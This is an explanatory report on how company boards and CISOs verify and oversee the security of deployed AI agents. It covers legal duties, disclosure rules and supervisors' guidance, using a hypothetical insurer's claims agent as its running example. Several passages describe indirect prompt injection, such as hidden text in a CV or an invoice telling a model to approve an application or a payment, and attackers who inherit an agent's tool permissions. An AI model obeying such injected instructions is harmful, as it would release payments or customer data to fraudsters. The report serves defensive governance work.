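# How boards and chief information security officers verify the security of deployed AI systems

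## What is being verified, and by whom?

Companies that use AI systems must verify, and often show regulators, that outsiders cannot turn those systems against them. Much of this work falls to the board and the chief information security officer (CISO). The board, made up of directors who oversee the company's management but do not run it day to day, must judge whether the systems are secure enough to use. The CISO, the executive who leads the company's security programme, must supply most of the evidence. Both rely on methods from ordinary software security, such as paying outsiders to attempt a break-in and asking auditors to check that controls exist. Unlike most software, however, an AI system may respond differently to the same request each time.

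The running example is a hypothetical insurer whose claims agent reads 10,000 incoming messages a day, looks up policy records, drafts replies and is allowed to approve payments of up to $500. The system counts as an AI agent because it takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text.

### The parts of the system

It is easy to think of the claims agent as a model, the trained program at the centre that takes in text and produces text. An attacker has a good deal more than that to aim at. A deployed AI system is the model in live use together with everything around it, which for the insurer comes to:

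- the model itself, which the insurer rents from a supplier and cannot inspect from the inside;
- the standing instructions in which the insurer's developers tell the model what a claims agent does;
- the data sources it reads, such as messages, attachments, policy records and notes from earlier cases;
- the tools it can call, each a piece of software that looks up a policy, sends a reply or releases a payment;
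- the permissions attached to those tools, which fix whose records the agent can open and how much it can pay;
- the surrounding software, from mail servers and databases to components that other suppliers provide.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand give a similar list in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They add that some agents create other agents to handle parts of a job, so the list can grow while the system is running.

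How reliable a safeguard is depends on which part of the system enforces it. If the $500 limit exists only as a sentence in the instructions, it works only as long as the model follows that sentence, and a clever message might cause the model to ignore it. If the payment software refuses anything over $500, no message to the model can change the limit. A policy document would describe both versions as "payments capped at $500", so a director who sees only the document can't tell which one the company has.

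### How attackers get at it

The attack specific to these systems is prompt injection, which makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in material the model will read later, and needs no access to the system. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. An attacker might target the insurer by putting a line of invisible text in a repair invoice that an honest customer forwards.

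This problem resembles SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers prevent SQL injection by writing queries in a form that stops the database from treating a visitor's text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it takes in the company's instructions and a stranger's letter as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve this problem. Filters and training can make an attack harder, but some risk remains after a company has applied its controls. If the company cannot tolerate this residual risk, the job may be a bad one to give to a language model.

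So the insurer needs to know how much a successful injection could cost. David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the claims agent, that includes opening policy records and approving payments. The $500 limit applies to each payment separately, so if 20 of the day's 10,000 messages succeeded, the loss could reach $10,000. David C also passes on a stricter design rule, that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. The insurer's design fails this rule because the agent can approve claims while reading email from a stranger, who can't.

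Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that it later makes wrong judgements. If the insurer trained its agent on past claims, fraudsters with enough accepted claims among them could train it to treat claims like theirs as normal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), lists poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on AI alongside evasion (inputs built to make a model misread them), privacy breaches and abuse.

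An agent can leak data without being corrupted. It collects users' requests, internal documents and the secret keys to its tools, and ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that such a store is attractive to attackers. Someone might get the claims agent to include another customer's policy details in a reply. A faulty tool can also leak records without an attacker.

Several of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios involve misused permissions. In one, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The company detects the attack late because the logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do. In another scenario, closer to the insurer's case, a customer-support agent keeps relying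 on authorisation checks made at start-up, and an intruder who has compromised an outside scheduling component moves from account records to billing and refunds.

AI systems are also exposed to the same problems as any other computer system, such as unpatched servers, stolen passwords and networks with no internal barriers. An intruder who gets into the insurer's policy database this way doesn't need to fool the model. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore want companies to manage AI security within their existing security programmes. They also want agents confined to low-risk, non-sensitive work, which would probably rule out an agent that reads policy records and moves money.

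### Attackers with AI, and attacks on AI

A board paper titled "AI and cyber risk" could be about whether the company can withstand attackers who use AI, or about whether the company's own AI systems are secure. Directors who confuse the two can mistake a good answer about attackers for evidence that the company's own AI systems are secure.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from NIST, separates defence against AI-assisted attackers ("Thwart") from the protection of a company's own AI ("Secure"). A third heading, "Defend", covers the use of AI in a company's security work. NIST slides describe the first two as "protecting the enterprise from AI" and "securing AI in the enterprise".

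The evidence differs too. Attackers use AI to scout targets, build tools and launch attacks at scale (ASD's ACSC, 2026), and Megas and colleagues expect the speed of these attacks to leave defenders less time to respond. Even a company with no AI of its own faces them. A board worried about such attacks should ask how fast the company patches its servers, whether staff can spot a well-forged email and how soon the business could recover. The answers would not show what the insurer's claims agent can reach or what happens when somebody tries to manipulate it. Even if the insurer patched every server within a day, it could still pay out on a doctored invoice.

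Securing AI systems overlaps with defending against AI-assisted attacks. Megas and colleagues treat well-secured AI systems as part of the groundwork for resisting such attacks, and a criminal might well use one model to write thousands of variants of a message meant to fool another. But the defences differ. Training and mail filtering protect against an email that tries to trick a claims clerk, while an AI claims agent's design and permissions protect against an email that carries instructions for the agent. The rest of this report concerns the security of a company's own AI systems.

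### Who does what

The Three Lines Model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, is the usual way to describe these roles. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revision of the model, dated 8 July 2026 and intended mainly for boards. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the older model's core structure.

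The board decides how much risk the company will take, gives management the resources to work within that limit, and oversees the result. Management owns the risk. At the insurer, that means the executives who run claims, because they put the agent to work. The CISO runs security, including the agent's access rights, the monitoring of its behaviour and incident response. Risk and compliance specialists monitor and challenge the people who run the business. Internal audit checks the whole arrangement and reports to the board, which hires and fires the head of audit. Outside testers and auditors also provide reports when a regulator expects them or when the board or management asks. The IIA calls the operating managers the first line, the risk specialists the second and internal audit the third.

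These checks are not all equally independent. The IIA's 2020 text of the model counts information security among the specialist functions that support and challenge operating managers, and it states that such functions are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. A CISO's independence is often weaker still, because the CISO operates the controls in question. When the insurer's CISO tells the board that the claims agent is secure, part of that report is a judgement on the CISO's own work. The report may be accurate, since nobody knows the controls better, but the board has reason to want a second opinion. Internal audit can give one only if it had no part in designing or running the controls. If auditors helped to design the payment rules, they cannot give independent assurance on them, and the board needs a qualified third party.

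There is some disagreement about who should do the security work. Peterson (2025), in *AI Red Teaming*, argues that existing IT and security teams cannot simply take on AI and that companies need dedicated AI security teams. Peterson works in marketing for TrojAI, which sells AI security and could benefit from this advice. The advice also conflicts with the agencies' less than it seems to, because a company can hire people who understand language models and still have them report to the CISO and follow the same risk rules as everyone else.

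Responsibility means having the work to do, while accountability means having to answer for the outcome. An engineer may be responsible for setting the claims agent's permissions, while the head of claims is accountable for the losses if those permissions are too broad. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025), written for directors, defines a risk owner as "a person who is accountable for a risk within an organisation". A board can delegate the work of managing risk to executives, but according to the IIA, it remains answerable to stakeholders for its oversight.

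AI agents make it easier to lose track of who is accountable for what. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after several agents split the planning, retrieval and execution. The company struggles to identify which component or design choice caused the error because the logs are scattered and the agents' reasoning is opaque. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend writing legal accountability and risk ownership into policy. For the insurer, that would mean naming a person responsible for the claims agent before it pays any claims. That person could then record a risk acceptance, which is a decision to live with the residual risk.

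### Testing and assurance

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to break into a defined set of systems, ending in a report of findings. NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing* describes testers using the same tools and techniques as a real adversary. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* notes that testers usually work under constraints. These constraints can leave much of an AI system outside the test.

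AI red teaming is adversarial testing of how an AI system behaves, including what people can get it to say or do. A red team testing the claims agent would write messages designed to make it disclose another customer's record or approve a payment it should refuse.

Definitions of "red teaming" differ on who does the testing and what it covers. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry describes structured testing, often in collaboration with an AI system's developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines it as third-party evaluation and treats it as one part of a wider testing programme. Peterson distinguishes it from penetration testing because it targets a model's behaviour and outputs rather than networks and software, but also lists the supporting infrastructure among the things a red team examines. A director who hears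 that the claims agent "passed red teaming" therefore still has to ask who tested it and which parts they could access.

Boards need assurance, and even a well-run test falls short of it. The phrase "gain assurance" appears in 16 of the 22 actions that the UK government's Code sets for directors. In the Code's glossary, to gain assurance is to "obtain and maintain confidence or verification" that the company's safeguards work dependably and meet the required standard, often through audits, reviews or outside validation. The word "maintain" means that one good result can't be treated as permanent. "Confidence or verification" is looser, since a director could feel confident with very little evidence. The IIA's 2020 text is stricter and defines assurance as "independent confirmation and confidence". For the claims agent, a workable definition between these two is justified confidence that a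 control works, based on evidence that someone has checked.

If testers send the agent 200 hostile messages and it approves no improper payment, that is a test result. Assurance requires someone to establish that the testers attacked the version now in use, that their messages resembled what a determined fraudster would send, and that nobody has since connected the agent to a new tool. Someone also has to confirm that the insurer fixed any other problems the testers found.

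The NCSC likens a penetration test to a health check, which finds problems early enough to treat them. Ministry of Testing's *Penetration testing (Pen testing)* compares it instead to a financial audit, in which outsiders check that the staff who keep the books every day are doing it properly. The audit comparison is more useful for a board. If outside testers find ten serious flaws in the claims agent, the insurer has to repair them, but the directors should be more troubled that the insurer's own people had missed them.

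Assurance therefore tends to reach a board separately from the CISO, the risk function, internal audit and outside firms, and someone has to combine it. Few companies do this well. IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% said their organisations were at an early stage of combining such work or had not started. Only 9% described a mature effort. The survey covered risk in general, and companies have had far less time to practise with AI agents.

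## What does the law require directors to do?

Most of the law on directors concerns how they oversee risk, and much less of it concerns whether what they oversee is secure. The insurer could lose money through its claims agent without any director having broken a rule, and a board that never asked about the agent could be in breach even if nobody had attacked it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that an AI system be secure, but it places that duty on companies, not directors. Banks and insurers also answer to financial supervisors, whose rules the next section covers.

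### Delaware and the duty to try

Most of the largest US companies are registered in Delaware, so its courts set the standard for their directors. Shareholders who think a board failed to watch a risk can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Lawyers call this kind of oversight suit a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 case. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court gave it two forms:

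- **No system.** The directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls".
- **Ignored warnings.** The directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, usually by disregarding "red flags".

Both forms require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Negligence is not enough. At most companies even gross negligence is not enough, because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for it. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Glasscock called this kind of claim "one of the most difficult" to get past a motion to dismiss.

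*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known lawsuit over board oversight to survive a motion to dismiss. It followed a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was inadequate for a risk that was "mission critical" to the business. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight* (2019) quotes the court as saying that a board must make a good-faith effort, "i.e., try", to set up a reasonable system for monitoring such risks at board level.

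If the insurer's CISO brings up the claims agent only when there is room on the agenda, the insurer has roughly the same arrangement as Blue Bell. The agent is arguably mission critical, because it handles so much of the customers' mail. A regular report to the board, even a poor one, would probably defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system, and the directors would not have to prove that the agent was secure.

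### Why the Marriott and SolarWinds claims failed

When Marriott bought the hotel group Starwood in 2016, hackers were already inside Starwood's reservation database. By the time Marriott found them in 2018, they had exposed the personal information of up to 500 million guests. Marriott's directors had ranked cybersecurity as the company's top risk for 2016 but ordered no specific check of Starwood's security before the purchase. This looks like the shareholders' best argument, but Vice Chancellor Will (2021) ruled in *Firemen's Retirement System of St. Louis v. Sorenson* that they had sued too late, more than three years after the purchase closed.

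The remaining claim concerned the board's conduct after Marriott bought Starwood. In February 2017, Marriott's chief information officer told the directors that Starwood did not require its hotels to follow the payment card industry's security standard. The full board's next update on cybersecurity came a year later. The shareholders argued that the board had ignored a red flag. Will disagreed, partly because card companies impose the standard by contract, so failing to meet it breaks no law. The chief information officer had also presented plans to close the gaps, which gave the directors reason to think that management was dealing with them. The UK's data protection regulator later fined Marriott £18.4 million over the attack, but Will did not think the fine helped the shareholders, because they had offered no facts suggesting that the directors knew of a breach of data protection law.

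SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, had a weaker record. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, the attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40%. According to the shareholders' complaint, which the court had to take as true at that stage:

- the full board did not discuss cybersecurity once in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack;
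- one committee heard a single briefing, and a follow-up planned for January 2020 never took place;
- the company used a password made up of its own name and "123", and nobody told the board after an outsider warned the IT team about it.

Glasscock dismissed the claim anyway. Two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity and one of them had discussed it, so the reporting was "subpar" but not absent. The directors had never heard about the password, so they could not have consciously ignored it. SolarWinds had also not broken any law on how to secure its systems, because the guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dealt with disclosure and the New York Stock Exchange's guide was not binding. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal for Glasscock's reasons in a short order, *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023).

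Both judges also gave weight to the fact that outsiders had committed the crime. Potter Anderson's *Firemen's Ret. Sys. of St. Louis v. Sorenson* describes as critical the point that Marriott was "the victim of an illegal act rather than the perpetrator". Glasscock doubted that a criminal's attack is closely enough connected to the board's conduct for directors to be liable, though he left the question open.

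An attack on the insurer's claims agent would fit the same pattern, since a fraudster who gets it to approve false claims is stealing from the insurer. Suppose the board read a red-team report showing that the agent paid out on doctored invoices, and did nothing. Customers or regulators might object, but on Will's reasoning the report is evidence of weak security, and a claim that directors ignored warnings normally needs evidence of illegal conduct. That would change if a law required the insurer to secure the agent and the directors knew the insurer was breaking it.

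It would be a mistake for bad test results to stop at the CISO. A cautious lawyer might prefer that, because SolarWinds' directors were legally safer for not knowing about the password.

Blue Bell's directors had heard nothing about food safety, and the court counted this against them. Marriott's directors fared better because they were told about problems along with a plan to address them, and had records to show it.

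### Claims that survive, and claims about AI

Oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss tend to involve a company that broke a regulator's rules. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (2026) recounts that Teligent, a generic drug maker, had to comply with federal drug regulations, but its board never formed an oversight committee or set up compliance reporting. Teligent's bankruptcy also helped the claim, because the company itself was then suing and faced an easier pleading standard than shareholders do, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Allows Another Caremark Claim to Proceed* reports that the court also allowed an ignored-warnings claim over Regions Bank's overdraft fees, which had led to a $191 million consent order with the federal consumer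 finance regulator.

The standard has not become easier for plaintiffs to meet since. On 13 August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed new oversight claims against Boeing's directors and officers, although it had allowed an earlier suit over the company's two fatal crashes to proceed in 2021. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, partners at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, report that the judge emphasised the deference courts owe directors. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) that bad faith remains hard to plead even after events that make headlines.

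A January 2023 ruling about McDonald's made explicit that officers owe a duty of oversight too. *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*, by Millard, Frank and colleagues, describes the allegation that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty covers the officer's own area, so a CISO who counts as an officer would presumably owe it for security. The court dismissed the suit on 1 March 2023, as Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) reports. The claim belonged to the company, and Duane Morris' *Demand Futility Saves McDonald's Former Executive* (2023) attributes Fairhurst's escape from liability to the rule that shareholders must first show why the board cannot decide whether to sue.

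Shareholders have now started to sue over AI, but mostly over the data that companies used to train it:

- Adobe's board faces a claim that it knowingly let the company train AI tools on other people's copyrighted material, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026).
- Microsoft's directors and officers face a suit of 30 June 2026 that also grew out of copyright, which The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026) describes.
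- Alphabet's board stands accused of ignoring warnings about copyright and biometric data, in the California suit that Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covers.

None of the three is about an attacker manipulating an AI system. This makes sense, because a hacked company can say that somebody else broke the law, but a company that infringes copyright has broken it itself.

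*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 14 May 2026) reported that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim about AI risk. *Operational AI Washing* (Akerman lawyers, Law360) also found no final decision but treats the older cases as a blueprint. *AI in the Boardroom* (Bafus, Bell and Grasso, 2026) says courts may extend the doctrine to mission-critical AI, and supports this with Will's remark that corporate governance "must evolve" as cybersecurity law advances. It does not mention that Will dismissed the case and wrote in the same opinion that growing cyber threats do not lower the threshold for a claim.

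Bafus and colleagues think that if the insurer used a second AI system to watch the claims agent and alert the board, the directors would need to know what that system was for, how the company chose it and how to judge its performance. The directors would not need to understand its algorithm, but they would have to act on evidence that it was missing problems.

### What US companies must disclose

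US securities law deals with cybersecurity mainly through disclosure. The SEC adopted two rules in July 2023. As adopted, Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires a listed company to describe in its annual report its processes, "if any", for managing material cybersecurity risks. The description must cover whether the company uses outside assessors and whether it checks risks from suppliers. The company must also explain how the board oversees cybersecurity risks and what management does about them. A company with a weak process could comply by describing that process accurately.

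Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The rule covers systems that the company uses as well as those it owns, so an attack through a rented model could qualify. A leak of every policyholder's medical history might be serious enough to report, but a $10,000 loss through the claims agent would almost certainly be too small. Banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw Item 1.05, so a company should check the current text before relying on this summary.

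Neither rule requires proof that a system is secure, but a company can be sued for claiming more security than it has. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its CISO over such statements, in a case covered in a later section. The insurer would run this risk if its annual report said something like "we rigorously test all our AI systems" when the last test took place before the agent could make payments.

### The UK: reasonable care and voluntary codes

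On paper, British directors are easier to hold liable for carelessness than Delaware directors. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence, so ordinary carelessness can be a breach. A British company also cannot excuse its directors from liability for negligence, as a Delaware company can in its charter. The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that the test starts from a reasonably diligent person in the same role and then takes account of the director's own knowledge. A director who used to run a security team may therefore face a higher standard than the others. But directors owe this duty to the company, so only the company, or shareholders with a court's permission, can bring a claim. Lewis Silkin knows of no landmark case in which a court has found a breach of section 174 over cyber governance.

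The UK government's Cyber Governance Code gives some guidance on what "reasonable" might mean. It sets out 22 actions under five principles: risk management; strategy; people; incident planning, response and recovery; and assurance and oversight. Under the code, directors should require formal reports at least quarterly, with metrics and an agreed tolerance for each. They should also take training themselves and make sure that the company rehearses its incident plan at least once a year. None of the actions mentions AI, although the government expects companies that adopt its separate AI Cyber Security Code to follow the Cyber Governance Code too.

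Companies are not legally required to follow the Code, but Lewis Silkin argues that a court could use it as a benchmark for what a diligent director would have done. The firm imagines a company that suffers a serious attack when its board has never discussed cyber risk and does not know the guidance exists. The argument is plausible for a board that negligent, but it is much less clear how a court would judge directors who received quarterly cyber reports that never mentioned the claims agent.

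On 15 April 2026 the government sent business leaders an open letter on AI cyber threats, urging them to make cyber risk a standing item on the board's agenda. The letter is mainly about attackers who use AI. In the passage that Lewis Silkin quotes, the government warns that models are becoming capable of "finding weaknesses in software, writing the code to exploit them". A board could follow this advice without ever discussing the security of its own AI. The law firm Slaughter and May passes on to company chairs a list of seven AI risks from the UK's data protection regulator. Five involve attackers using AI, and the other two, data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, are attacks on AI systems themselves.

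The government followed up with a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which Slaughter and May describe as voluntary, and sent it to many of the UK's largest organisations. Through the pledge, the government asks boards to implement the Code and take regular training from the NCSC, and encourages companies to require improvements from their suppliers. Slaughter and May cite a 2026 government survey in which 68% of large organisations oversaw cyber risk at board level, compared with 31% of all businesses.

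Boards of listed companies have a more demanding task under the UK Corporate Governance Code. For each financial year beginning on or after 1 January 2026, they should declare whether the company's material controls were effective, or explain why they have not done so. This comes closer than any other UK measure to requiring evidence of security, because the directors must conclude whether the controls worked. They also decide which controls are material. The insurer's board would probably leave out the $500 payment limit and include the controls on who can open policy records. The claims agent can open those records too, so the directors could not honestly call the controls effective without knowing what the agent might do with its access.

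### The EU: duties on the board and on the system

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure, but not insurance. Article 20 requires a company's management body to approve the company's security measures, oversee their implementation and take training. The management body can also be held liable when the company breaks the directive's security requirements, with the details left to national law.

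Beyond oversight, a company must take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and have a way of assessing whether they work. A hospital whose agent reads referral letters and books scans would have to cover that agent along with the rest of its network. If the hospital's security was very poor, it would be in breach even if its directors had attended every training session. But it would not have to show that nobody could manipulate the agent, which might be impossible because prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

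NIS2 also lets regulators bar a chief executive without any conviction (Constantin, 2026, *The AI cybersecurity war has a new front line star*), but only at companies that the directive classes as essential. The authority must first try ordinary enforcement measures and, if those fail, set a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can seek a temporary ban, which ends once the company has fixed the problem. A chief executive therefore risks a ban by leaving a known fault unrepaired after repeated orders, not simply because the company was hacked.

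The AI Act regulates the AI system itself. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where relevant, this includes measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to mislead a model. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, is responsible for meeting these requirements and must document and assess the system before putting it on the market.

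A company that only uses a high-risk system (a "deployer" in the Act) has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system runs, assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It does not have to repeat the provider's security tests.

Neither set of duties would probably apply to the insurer's claims agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims handling. However, if the insurer turned the same rented model into a tool for pricing health cover, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the Article 15 duties itself. A company could easily miss this change, because the model and the supplier would be the same as before.

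None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Are directors "personally liable" for AI security?

Directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee AI security, but courts have so far been reluctant to find such a failure after a cyberattack. Bafus and colleagues warn that directors who consistently ignore AI governance may face personal liability, and NIS2 expressly provides for it. But none of the laws discussed here makes a director liable simply because somebody broke into an AI system. A Delaware plaintiff has to show bad faith, and a British company has to show that its director's carelessness caused a loss. The AI Act's fines for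 breaches of the high-risk rules fall on companies.

Directors can face difficulties even if they never lose in court. Shareholders of a Delaware company can demand its internal records before they sue, and Marriott handed over roughly 3,000 pages. A lawsuit also costs money to defend, although directors' and officers' insurance may cover it. The D&O Diary notes that a copyright dispute, which such a policy would not normally cover, can lead to a covered claim if shareholders accuse the directors of breaching their duties.

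Records can also help the directors. SolarWinds had minutes showing that its audit committee discussed cybersecurity in April 2020, but it did not produce them until after the shareholders had filed their complaint, and the two sides then argued over whether the court could consider them. The insurer's directors would be in a stronger position if their minutes already showed when they first discussed the claims agent, what the CISO told them about it and what they decided to do.

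## What have financial supervisors told boards about AI security?

A financial supervisor can ask for an insurer's test reports at any time and order changes without proving bad faith, whereas a court judges a board after something has gone wrong and somebody has sued. Supervisors have also been more specific than judges about what directors should know about AI. The most detailed account comes from Australia, where the regulator examined how large institutions were using AI.

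### What the Australian regulator found

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees. In late 2025 it reviewed AI at some of the largest, and in April 2026 it wrote to every institution it regulates about the results. The main letter (APRA, 2026) sets out expectations for boards, and an attachment gives longer observations for executives, including CISOs.

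Every institution APRA reviewed was adopting AI, and many were testing or introducing it in areas such as claims triage, loan applications and customer contact. Their boards were keen on the benefits, but many directors were still learning enough about the technology to challenge management about the risks. APRA also found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations.

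A vendor's presentation can be accurate without showing whether the insurer's own system is secure. Suppose the model's vendor shows the directors how many attacks the model resisted in testing. The vendor probably ran those tests without connecting the model to the insurer's policy records or payment tool, and it may not know what permissions the insurer gave the claims agent.

The executives' attachment says that systems for managing identity and access had not adjusted to "nonhuman actors such as AI agents", a problem the insurer's CISO would recognise. Companies built these systems for employees, who have managers and job descriptions and eventually leave. A claims clerk who opened thousands of policy records in a day would probably set off an alarm, but the claims agent opens that many on a normal day.

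APRA also saw gaps in what security testing covered, both for the institutions' own AI and for attackers who use AI. It does not say which systems the tests missed. One likely cause is that suppliers increasingly add AI to software the institutions already have. If the claims agent had arrived as a new feature in the insurer's existing claims software, the insurer might not have thought to add it to the list of systems to test.

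Staff were also using AI tools outside approved controls, and institutions often relied on written policy or on catching misuse afterwards, even though they could have blocked it. A $500 payment limit that exists only in the agent's instructions has the same weakness.

APRA found that contracts with suppliers were often out of date, with little evidence of specific terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes to how suppliers handle data. Some institutions depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI, and few had tested a way to leave a critical provider. Without a term on model updates, the insurer's supplier could replace the model overnight, and the insurer might keep relying on tests of the old one.

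APRA's criticism of assurance matters most for verification. Institutions relied on point-in-time tests, which describe a system as it was on the test dates, and on sampling, in which an auditor might check 50 of the month's claims decisions. APRA judged both "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few institutions had continuous monitoring that would catch a failing control promptly. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially agents, so the checks often came after the system was in use.

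APRA refers only to "few", "some" and "many" institutions and does not say how many it reviewed, so the testing gaps could have affected a handful of companies or nearly all of them. Still, its account is more credible than most industry surveys because a supervisor can demand internal documents and has no security product to sell. APRA looked at large institutions, which can usually afford more security staff, so smaller insurers are unlikely to be doing better.

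### What it expects of boards and executives

At a minimum, APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management, and to oversee an AI strategy that fits the institution's risk appetite. That strategy should extend monitoring to suppliers and set "clearly defined triggers" for acting when a system does not work as expected.

The second expectation requires more of directors than Delaware law does, because somebody has to define failure in advance to set a trigger. The insurer's board might agree to remove the claims agent's power to pay if it approves three fraudulent claims in a week, or if the supplier changes the model without notice. An "amber" rating in a quarterly report would not work as a trigger, because it does not specify when to switch the agent off.

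The expectations for executives are longer. The ones that bear most directly on security are:

- controls against AI-specific attacks, including strong management of privileged access, timely patching, penetration testing and controls over agents;
- security testing of code that AI has written, and of software components and libraries;
- an inventory of AI tools and uses, with clear ownership from design through to retirement;
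- a credible fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation;
- contracts that give enough transparency and room for audit, and a map of the supply chain that includes the suppliers' own suppliers;
- security assessments before launch and throughout the system's life, with continuous monitoring in proportion to how critical the use is;
- risk and audit teams that can assess AI systems independently, agents included.

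Penetration testing is one of several controls here, and it is also a point-in-time test, which APRA says institutions rely on too much. The regulator evidently considers such tests necessary but insufficient. If the insurer's CISO brings the board only a clean penetration test from March, the insurer has met only part of the first item on the list.

APRA also expects human involvement in high-risk decisions but doesn't define which decisions those are. A single $500 payment probably isn't one, but letting an agent make thousands of such payments looks more like one. The insurer would have to explain how it decided which decisions were high-risk.

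APRA criticises institutions for treating AI risk as "just another technology", which appears to conflict with the Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to keep AI security within existing programmes. But APRA also says that its own standards are technology-neutral and already apply to AI. The two positions are compatible if the insurer keeps the same chain of responsibility for the claims agent as for its other systems but changes the checks it runs.

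The letter is guidance and creates no new legal duty, but a binding standard, CPS 234, already makes the board ultimately responsible for information security. It requires a systematic testing programme run by skilled and independent specialists, and a review at least once a year of whether that programme is sufficient. Management must report to the board or senior executives any weakness found in testing that the company cannot fix promptly. CPS 234 does not mention AI agents, but the letter indicates how the regulator is likely to interpret it. APRA says it will take stronger supervisory action against institutions that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity, and will pursue enforcement where appropriate.

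### Singapore puts oversight first and controls a year later

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, adds that this includes generative AI and AI agents, so an insurer in Singapore could not treat the AI agent that handles its claims as ordinary office software.

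Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that institutions are expected to strengthen oversight with clear accountabilities, manage AI risks across the whole life cycle, and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. According to Tan, the board and senior management are to set a clear risk appetite, along with frameworks, policies and procedures. Before anyone set the claims agent's payment limit at $500, the insurer's board and senior management would need to decide how much fraud and exposure of customer data the insurer could tolerate.

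CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that MAS holds institutions accountable for the AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party develops, operates or provides it. If the claims agent sent one customer another customer's medical history, the insurer could not avoid responsibility by blaming the company that supplied the model. By contrast, the EU's AI Act makes the provider mainly responsible for the security of high-risk systems.

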